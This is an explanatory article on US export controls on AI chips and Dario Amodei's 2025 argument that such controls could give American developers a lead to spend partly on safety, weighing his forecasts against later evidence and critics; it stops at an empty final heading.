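# Chip Export Controls as an Alternative to Relaxing AI Safety: The Argument and Its Record, 2025–2026

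## Chips, export rules and the China objection before January 2025

Export controls on AI chips are United States rules that require a government licence to sell or transfer certain advanced processors to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022, citing military reasons. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap AI model, Dario Amodei also defended the controls on safety grounds. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI developer with Chinese competitors, argued that controls tight enough to hold China back would give American companies spare time, some of which they could use to make their systems safe. His argument responds to the older "China objection", which claims that safety measures that slow American AI developers will let China overtake them.

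### What the objection claims

The China objection is aimed at four safety practices. The first is testing a new model before its release, by the developer or outside evaluators, for instance to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The second is setting conditions for pausing, under which a developer commits to stop training or hold a model back if tests find a danger that its safeguards cannot contain. The third is requiring developers to protect unreleased models from theft. The fourth is binding law, which can make any of the other three a legal duty.

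Some safety practices burden AI companies much more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that defends safety laws, finds that recent American bills make modest demands on the largest companies: publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could cause mass casualties, and report bad results to the government. It estimates that complying would cost about 1% as much as training a model, a rough figure from people who work at AI companies. A pause would be a greater burden because it would delay development by months, and the China objection is about delays of that kind.

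The objection makes four claims: safety measures take time or money; Chinese developers will not take the same measures; the American lead, meaning the time Chinese developers need to match the best American models, is short enough for the difference to matter; and a world in which China leads in AI is worse than one in which American companies took fewer precautions. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who made the second claim to a Vox reporter. The executive did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had decided to.

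American companies were using the China argument against regulation well before chatbots. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea by Transformer, an outlet that covers AI policy, goes back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. By April 2023, AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* described the argument as a standard way for industry and national security figures to resist regulation of large technology companies, in antitrust and data privacy as much as in AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said, in remarks reported by Fortune (2023), that talk of AI in Washington becomes "a completely different conversation" once somebody raises China.

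The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before release. Transformer reports that a campaign website funded by Andreessen's firm warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief, which leads governments to give up safety oversight in the expectation that dominance in AI will make them secure.

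The people who make the objection often profit from it, which is a reason to check it but does not refute it. Critics have mostly disputed its picture of China. Transformer, whose main funder also finances work on catastrophic risk, points out that China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and is largely about spreading applications through industry. If so, the two countries may not be pursuing the same goal. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do say that they want general intelligence, so this point weakens the objection but does not refute it. Amodei accepted most of the objection but challenged its third step, the shortness of the lead, by proposing to lengthen the lead through chip controls.

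### Why chips, and which chips

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them against huge amounts of text or other data until the outputs are good. Nearly all of that work is multiplying matrices. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, suit it because they do thousands of small calculations at the same time, and Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market for data-centre GPUs. The amount of calculation available for such work is called compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and rose by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Chips improve far more slowly, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit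 numbers doubles every 1.43 years. Developers make up the difference with more chips and longer training runs.

Compute is also easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Ansari takes three reasons from earlier work. Training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can deny buyers access to chips, and the amount of computation can be measured. Algorithms and data are harder to detect, withhold and measure because they travel as files and ideas.

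Developers train and run models on the same kinds of chip, but the two jobs depend on different features of it. In training, thousands of chips work on one model at once and have to combine their results after every small step, so slow connections between them leave expensive processors idle. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips per copy. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and the processor has to read the weights from memory again for each piece, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. A good training chip therefore needs a lot of computing power and fast links to other chips, while a chip with mediocre computing power can still run models well if its memory is fast. American regulators have limited computing power, links and memory at different times, and the order in which they did so explains much of what Chinese companies were able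 to buy.

### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of goods with technical descriptions, and anyone sending a listed good to a listed destination must apply for a licence. BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications: with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban. It also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and institutes and requires a licence for sales to them. The foreign direct product rules extend its controls to goods made in other countries with American technology or software. Without these rules the chip controls would have little effect, because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

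The first round of controls took effect on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category, 3A090, for advanced AI chips, required a licence to send them to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, restricted chipmaking equipment, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips. BIS skipped the usual advance notice, later explaining that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

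The rule's stated purpose was to keep China from using AI and supercomputers for nuclear weapons design, military planning and the surveillance of its citizens. It does not mention buying time for AI safety. According to Transformer, though, a lead in AI was part of the motive from the start, because some officials feared that whoever first built general AI would gain an irreversible advantage. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, as one of the rule's architects.

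### The H800 and the limit on communication speed

BIS drew the October 2022 line with two conditions, and a chip fell under the control only if it met both. The first was a rate of data transfer to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second was a measure of raw calculation that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

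TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform. The factor 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and b is the length in bits of the numbers involved. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800.

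The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by making chips that failed one. It released the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips as the A100 and H100 with slower connections. (The H800 was also slower on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation and hardly at all for AI.) Nvidia's specifications list the H100's links at 900 gigabytes per second and the H800's at 400. For AI training, the H800 could calculate as fast as the H100, but its slower links made it harder to coordinate many chips. Good engineers can partly program around that limit, and DeepSeek reportedly did so with a few thousand H800s.

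The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it acknowledged that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new rule dropped the communication-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a data-centre chip under control. To stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a few large ones, it also controlled chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a high performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. A lower tier covered chips that a well-funded buyer could still use for training.

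Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the new density threshold with capturing the A800 and H800. By the figures above, ending the communication test would have been enough to capture them, since both chips score over 4,800. The redesigned chips had been legal to export for most of a year, and the rule did not affect those already in China.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025 with the strongest chip that each set of rules allowed Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chip was 3.54 times as powerful as the best one allowed under the 2022 rules, and 23.6 times as powerful as the best one allowed under the tightened rules as they stood in January 2025. The tightening therefore cut the power of the best legal chip by more than five-sixths. The best legal chip was now the H20, another Nvidia design for China, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400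 at which one of the lower tier's tests began. The comparison uses the specifications of single chips and assumes no smuggling and no equivalent chips from other countries. Buyers can also partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The researchers doubt that such gaps last. Their main precedent is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the machines from American and continental rivals.

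### Subsidiaries, memory and the world map

The October 2023 rules also responded to a finding by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a licence requirement for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also extended the presumption of denial to all 22 embargoed countries and Macau, and added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List. BIS only asked for comments on remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. The rules on shipments did not cover a Chinese company that rented time on chips in a foreign data centre, because it imported nothing.

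In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM has become scarcer relative to need. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and speed double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half the pace of calculation. The control covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. They read this as generally leaving the old HBM2 standard free and restricting everything newer. The control applies to memory sold by itself, which a Chinese chipmaker would need to build its own rival to Nvidia's products. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the limits for the processor.

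The last and, on paper, largest round of export controls before DeepSeek's release was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in mid-January 2025, days before it left office. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the framework gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips, placed near-total restrictions on countries under arms embargo, and capped the computing power that the rest of the world, including some annoyed allies, could import. The caps addressed the problem of October 2023, that chips accumulating in a third country can end up serving Chinese users. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

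### Controls on models

The diffusion framework also extended export controls to model weights for the first time. It covered the weights of the most advanced models, if their developers kept them private and trained them with more than 10^26 operations. Transformer says the October 2022 rules already covered model weights, but the text of those rules deals with chips, computers and the equipment to make them. Weights are harder to control than chips because anyone who obtains the file can copy it for free, whereas chips come from a few factories and a second one costs as much as the first. The framework applied only to closed models because once a developer has published a model's weights, there is nothing left to license.

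Access to a running model differs from the export of chips or weights, because a user abroad can send the model questions and receive answers while both stay in the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used the law behind the chip controls to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It lifted the order on 30 June, after eighteen days, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

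## Amodei's case after DeepSeek, January and February 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of steps before it answers. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025) describes it as the first model to publicly match OpenAI's reasoning model o1. DeepSeek had reported in December that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million. By 27 January, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in reaction to the release. Some commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed, but Amodei concluded that they had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

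Amodei made his case in three texts over about a month, the first of which came out before R1. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January and was addressed to the incoming administration. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The two wrote about national power, arguing that the countries that build powerful AI first will gain an economic and military advantage, and that those countries should be democracies. They came closest to AI safety in one sentence, which asked the government to assess the national security threats that AI systems pose.

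About a week after R1's release, Amodei responded to the uproar over it in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Much of the essay analyzes what DeepSeek's models cost to train, and the rest defends the controls as a way to keep democracies ahead. It does not propose slowing down.

That proposal appears in an interview with Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, a podcast and newsletter, dated 5 February. Schneider pointed out that people worried about AI safety, Amodei among them, had warned for years against a race, and asked how he had come to support export controls. Amodei's answer connected chips with safety. Taken together, the three texts give an argument with four premises:

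1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will need millions of chips.
2. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.
3. Without those chips China will fall behind, which gives the United States a lead.
4. American developers can spend part of the lead on making their systems safe and still stay ahead.

In the op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger argue for export controls and an American lead but don't say how many chips are involved. Amodei gives a figure, millions of chips, in the essay. He talks about using the lead for safety only in the interview, so someone who read just the essay would think his aim was American dominance.

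Premises 1 to 3 are forecasts, and Amodei gave dates and quantities for them, so readers can compare them with the events of 2025 and 2026. Premise 4 is partly a proposal, because it depends on what American companies and legislators choose to do with any lead they gain. Testing it means checking whether they used that lead.

### Millions of chips by 2026 or 2027

Amodei's estimate of the chips required is based on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve smoothly across many tasks as developers put more computation into training them. He and his later co-founders were among the first to document this, when they worked at OpenAI. The essay gives an invented example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. A developer that wants steady progress therefore has to spend ten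 times as much at each step.

Amodei concluded that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In their op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger similarly wrote that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, and able to complete computer tasks that take people months or years. A few weeks after the interview, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei forecast AI of this kind within two to four years. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" sure, and said that if he was wrong people would laugh at him for a decade.

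The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. DeepSeek had not confirmed the number. Amodei valued the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had no more than two or three times as many, so he described DeepSeek as "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies".

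Amodei's statement that DeepSeek was hardly short of chips is awkward for a defender of the controls, because it implies that they had not yet held back China's strongest developer by much. Three weeks earlier, he and Pottinger had cited as evidence that the controls worked a remark by the head of a leading Chinese AI firm that the embargo on high-end chips was his main obstacle. Both can be true if a company has enough chips for its current model but too few for the next one, which seems to have been Amodei's view. In a footnote he predicted that the controls would make the gap in chips "grow greatly on the next generation of clusters" (large groups of chips that work together on one job). So the lead he wanted to use mostly did not exist yet when he wrote, and he expected it by 2026 or 2027.

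### How China might get the chips anyway

China could smuggle chips, use chips in other countries, or make its own. Amodei addressed all three possibilities, and his answer on smuggling was the most quantitative.

Amodei thought the controls could stop a Chinese company from getting a million chips. He did not expect them to stop one from getting a few tens of thousands, and thought they were not designed to. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a million chips might also be physically difficult to move. His valuation of DeepSeek's fleet works out at about $20,000 a chip, which would put a million chips at about $20 billion. He told ChinaTalk that the economic activity involved would be in the tens of billions and "approaching 100 billion".

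The argument is plausible for a single buyer but weaker for a whole country. If twenty companies each smuggled in as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly owned, they would have a million in total, and each would be hiding only $1 billion worth. Nobody could train one enormous model on all of those chips at once, the use that worried Amodei most, because they would sit in twenty separate data centres. The chips could still run a lot of finished models. Amodei did not discuss this case or estimate how many chips smugglers had already brought into China.

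He also read DeepSeek's reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working. The H800s were legal until October 2023 and the H20s were still legal, so only the H100s would have had to be smuggled or bought through a shell company abroad. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls. Amodei argued that if loopholes were always available, DeepSeek would have a full fleet of H100s. The inference is shaky because a company that could buy H800s lawfully had little reason to smuggle many H100s. Amodei himself told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that developers could train around the H800's slower links.

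Chips outside China were a bigger gap in the controls. Amodei and Pottinger warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import advanced American chips. They wanted the US government to let such countries have the chips only if their data centres met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exported hardware and keep the largest data centres in the United States or closely allied countries.

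Schneider then asked about Chinese companies, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, that openly rent computing power from American cloud providers. Amodei was less worried about this, because the provider can cut off access at once, whereas a company that owns chips can "make model after model". But he noted that a customer keeps any model it has finished training, and he said that renting would eventually need to stop, or at least stop at scale. By his own account, controlling chip shipments alone was not enough to keep computing power from Chinese developers.

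Amodei argued that China's own chips were unlikely to catch up during the years that mattered most for AI. He and Pottinger wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips, the best made in China, were substantially less capable than Nvidia's best, and that they knew of no noteworthy Ascend cluster outside China. They also quoted the chief executive of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, who expected American restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chips. Schneider raised Nvidia's usual objection with Amodei, that every chip Nvidia does not sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but called that period "like an eternity" in AI. He thought the critical time was 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and that policy should focus on those years.

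Weeks later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia and said the gap might take ten or twenty years to close. He also conceded that the controls might be stimulating China. By then he was describing the critical period as "the next ten year", much longer than the window in the essay. This makes his case harder to defend, because China has more time to catch up within the longer window. His colleague Tarun Chhabra kept to a short window later in 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, where he expected transformative AI within three years. At least one part of the hardware forecast has some support. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that the limits on chipmaking tools significantly slowed the growth of China's capacity to make chips.

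Amodei also wanted to ban the H20. He thought the chip was unsuitable for training a base model such as V3 but good for inference. Reasoning models had made inference more important because they produce long chains of text, and developers use large amounts of that text to train them further. DeepSeek might therefore have used H20s for part of the work on R1. Amodei did not want the controls to cover ordinary goods such as gaming consoles.

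### One power or two

In the essay, Amodei describes two possible worlds in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks which one comes about depends on China's supply of chips. American companies have millions of chips in both. If China does too, the world is "bipolar", and both countries have AI systems that cause extremely rapid advances in science and technology. He doubts that the balance would last. Even with AI of equal quality, he argues, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead in everything.

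Amodei argues that if China cannot get the chips, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having these AI systems. He thinks this temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can eventually help to build better AI. He says the aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

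In the interview, Amodei gave a different, safety-related reason to avoid the two-power world. He said that when two rivals are closely matched, each has every economic and military reason to keep going, and neither will stop without very strong evidence of danger. Each also has to worry that the other's systems are unsafe as well as hostile. He said that in Anthropic's test, DeepSeek's models had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out hard-to-find information about biological weapons. He did not think current models were dangerous in this way but thought models might be within a year or so. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he gave no figures for the test.

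Amodei gave conflicting reasons for wanting a lead in his essay and his ChinaTalk interview. In the essay he valued a lead because it could grow, as the country that was ahead used its AI to build better AI, whereas in the interview he valued it because the leader could pause for a while. A country cannot use the same months to extend its lead and to pause. He also told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible", which is hard to reconcile with the essay's "commanding and long-lasting lead". He hoped the United States would use its two years to negotiate an international arrangement for AI from a position of strength, and said he did not think a plan to crush its adversaries would work.

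Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, had already attacked the strategy Amodei called the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead in AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

Chinese engineers also objected, mostly to the essay. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collects reactions from private chat groups, where many found the essay partly right but small-minded. "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter," one person wrote. It also translates a long rebuttal by an engineer, who argues that any well-funded team could have reached DeepSeek's level by following known methods. He sees AI as more like energy or cloud computing, which many countries end up having, than nuclear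 weapons, and concludes that there will be no one-power world, whatever the United States does about chips.

But the engineer grants that the restrictions make high-end chips harder to get and that "some breakthroughs may be delayed". A delay alone is a serious problem for the essay, which hopes for a lasting advantage, but hardly one for the interview, which argues for using part of a lead on safety. The interview's argument would still work if China caught up completely in 2029, provided the Americans had used the time before then.

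### Two years ahead, six months for safety

Amodei began his answer to Schneider by accepting the China objection, which critics had raised against recent American safety bills. "That argument is absolutely correct," he said. He wanted to stay ahead of China and to guard against the dangers of the systems American companies were building, but he thought the two aims conflicted. His best guess at a way to do both was "something like export controls", though he said "it may be futile, it may not work out".

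He then gave the example of a two-year American lead. The United States could spend six months of it making its own systems safe and still be ahead, by eighteen months if nothing else changed. With no lead, the same six months would put the country six months behind.

Subtracting six months from a 24-month lead, as the example does, is correct only if Chinese developers keep the same pace while the Americans wait. If they speed up, because they can copy published methods or learn from the outputs of the leader's models, a six-month delay would shorten the lead by more than six months. Two years was also the largest gap that Amodei thought possible and the one he wanted policy to aim for. In the essay, he had placed DeepSeek's V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older. A six-month delay would cut a lead of that size to between one and four months.

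Amodei distinguished between staying ahead by accelerating and staying ahead by holding a rival back. The faster a country accelerates, the sooner dangerous systems arrive and "the less time you have to be careful". Holding China back delays its progress without changing the American timetable. He therefore called controls a partial way around the trade-off between speed and caution, since a larger gap lets the United States be more careful and still have the same lead left.

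He did not choose only the second way, however, and told ChinaTalk that some acceleration would be necessary. The op-ed welcomes Trump's promises to speed up the construction of AI data centres through better energy infrastructure and fewer burdensome regulations. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that the industry would need about fifty gigawatts of additional power by 2027. If the extra power and data centres make American AI arrive a year earlier, six months of testing does not make up for the lost preparation time. How much caution his programme allows depends on the balance between the two ways, which he did not specify.

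Even if the United States leads China, an American company that uses that lead to take more care over safety still has American rivals close behind it. Amodei's solution was legislation, since one law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and each can then rely on the others to take the same precautions. He thought that without a law, a company that sets a good example still puts pressure on the others, because regulators will notice the difference. Anthropic's own history suggests that this pressure is limited. Amodei told CFR that just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He believed the delay had "real commercial consequences", and OpenAI started the race anyway.

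The lead can also disappear through theft. If Chinese agents steal the weights of a finished American model, China has that model without needing the chips to train it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping the strongest models from state spies for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models that are good at cybersecurity. Anthropic then operated at the second level of its own security scale, which he described as strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company, while protection against states comes at the fourth and fifth levels. A thief would need chips to run a stolen model for many users, and would find it much harder to build the next model from it, so a chip shortage would still have some effect. Algorithmic ideas are easier to steal. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described some that are worth $100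 million and fit in a few lines of code.

An agreement with China would make the scheme less necessary, and Amodei thought one was worth trying for but unlikely to achieve much. American companies have a common government, he said, while the two countries are in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He had also heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety. He could imagine treaties that make things 10% safer. He thought truly convincing evidence that AI threatened civilisation might change more, and he told people who want a pause that their first task was to produce it.

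Critics reply that the controls damage the prospects for cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach upends progress towards a global framework for AI safety and adds a risk of conflict between the United States and China. If that is right, the controls harm safety as well as help it, and Amodei's example counts only the benefit. His doubts about China's interest in cooperation partly answer this objection, but they rest on what he had heard about talks he did not attend.

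### Does scarcity make Chinese engineers better?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared on 29 January, at the height of the reaction to R1. It mentions the black market in chips and the use of computers abroad, but identifies a more fundamental problem: "Scarcity fosters innovation." American companies with huge amounts of computing power feel little pressure to use it efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers could not get the best chips in such numbers, so they looked for better ways to train models on what they had. Once China also makes its own leading chips, which the commentary treats as inevitable, it will have both the computing power and the efficient methods. Brookings therefore recommends that the United States try to outpace its rivals through domestic investment and light regulation instead of trying to hold them back.

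This argument threatens Amodei's case because, if the controls speed up Chinese research by more than they hold it back, they produce no extra months for safety work. The recommended alternative also gives up the time for caution that he wanted, since the country would stay ahead only by moving faster. The commentary makes its case conditional on DeepSeek's claims about training costs. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, and says that donations do not influence its authors.

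Amodei denied that scarcity had caused the innovation, saying that DeepSeek had roughly the resources of an American company and succeeded because its engineers were very talented. This depends on the unconfirmed report of 50,000 chips. His second reply is better because it does not depend on that report. A more efficient method makes every chip more productive, so it helps a company with many chips as well as one with few. At the Council on Foreign Relations he gave the example of a mediocre model that used to cost $1 billion and now costs $10 million because of better methods. Spending $1 billion now buys a much better model, so it matters more than before to stop a rival from spending it. He also wrote that American companies would soon adopt DeepSeek's methods and would still spend billions.

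Others reached a similar conclusion. Ball argued that R1 exposed weaknesses in American AI policy but did not invalidate the controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published on the same day as the interview, rejected the argument that efficiency gains prove the controls have backfired, and its title calls for "smarter" ones. But the objection has persisted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips, and says Chinese laboratories are adapting to the hardware limits. But it also accepts evidence that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

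Amodei's reply about efficiency holds only while more chips keep producing better models and efficient methods spread to both sides at about the same speed. DeepSeek published its methods, which helped American companies, but a Chinese company that kept its methods secret would gain an advantage they could not copy. The size of the lead depends on whether a shortage of chips makes Chinese methods improve so much faster than American ones that it makes up for the shortage. Neither Brookings nor Amodei had evidence on that in January 2025. They were arguing about one company and two models, and nobody could observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

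### Anthropic's interest in the argument

Anthropic sells access to AI models, and DeepSeek had just begun to offer a strong one at a much lower price. Amodei opened the essay by setting aside whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his. Later in the essay he wrote that on coding, personal style and some other tasks there was "just no comparison" between DeepSeek and Claude. In the interview he said that Anthropic's main competitors were those who release strong models, whether or not they publish the weights, and that DeepSeek might now belong in the same category as OpenAI and Google. He added that whether Chinese companies could scale up to millions of chips "will be determined by the export control". He was asking the government for a policy that would limit a competitor, and most of the losses would fall on Nvidia and its Chinese customers.

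Amodei argued that controls need not keep the benefits of AI from China. He proposed that Chinese users rent time on American models for drug development or energy research, while the provider blocks military uses. The plan would also create business for American developers like Anthropic, because China would buy access to models it could not build itself.

The Decoder reported in January 2026 that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Current Affairs blames both the profit motive and what it regards as a childish picture of democracies locked in battle with autocracies. But the safety laws Amodei wanted would bind Anthropic too, and he and Pottinger called for tighter controls in an op-ed published two weeks before the release of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The op-ed's timing is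 weaker evidence of disinterest than it looks, because V3 was already out and Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer.

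## Whether chips were the bottleneck: turning a chip shortage into months

If DeepSeek had found a way to build strong AI with few chips, the United States would gain little by withholding chips from China. Amodei devotes most of his essay to arguing that it had not. He bases this on three processes that set the cost of an AI model, including the scaling that led him to expect that millions of chips would be needed.

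Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Amodei calls the size of such a gain a "compute multiplier". In his example, a multiplier of 2 would let a developer build a $10 million model for $5 million. He wrote that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of 2 and once in a while one of 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, apparently including gains from better hardware. He expected companies to put the savings into smarter models, because these are worth so much to them.

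Developers occasionally find a new kind of training to spend money on. Until 2023 they mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 several companies added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reasoning that ends in correct answers. They were spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point", when several companies could cheaply turn a good pretrained model into a good reasoning model, and predicted it would soon pass. R1 was therefore weak evidence about chips, and V3, the pretrained model it was built on, was the better one to examine.

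### Was DeepSeek-V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei credited DeepSeek with real innovations in V3. Its engineers found a better way to manage the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. They also took "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each word, further than others had. But he denied that V3 had broken the trend in costs.

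Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". With costs falling fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which Amodei estimated should halve the training cost again. A model of V3's quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet (4 × 2 = 8).

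Eight times DeepSeek's reported $6 million is $48 million, so V3 was on the trend if Sonnet cost about that much, and more expensive than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost less. The result depends heavily on the fourfold guess. With the 2020 rate of 1.68, V3 should have cost about 30% as much as Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $20 million. Amodei knew what Sonnet cost but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether V3 beat the trend.

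The $6 million also covers only one training run. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the figure misleading because it leaves out research, experiments and data. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's computation. At that ratio, developing V3 would have taken computation worth $30 million or more. The 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek, worth about $1 billion, were what the company had for all its work. The $6 million is closer to what a rival would pay to repeat the training once it knew how.

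The chip count is in doubt too. In July 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai saw minutes of a meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the minutes put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek would then have had fewer than 10,000 before those deliveries, eighteen months after it was reported to have 50,000. H20s, which have only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, may explain part of the difference, but they could explain all of it only if nearly the whole fleet were H20s. DeepSeek has confirmed neither number.

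Amodei's prediction that companies would spend their savings on more computation has held up better. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* argued early in 2025 that DeepSeek's models had increased demand for chips, and that the effect was visible in H100 and H200 prices. Over the rest of that year, OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that counts AI chips. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* records a similar view among Chinese specialists, that DeepSeek's methods might not drastically change the long-run need for computing power and that most companies were struggling to get enough.

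### From a chip ratio to a lag

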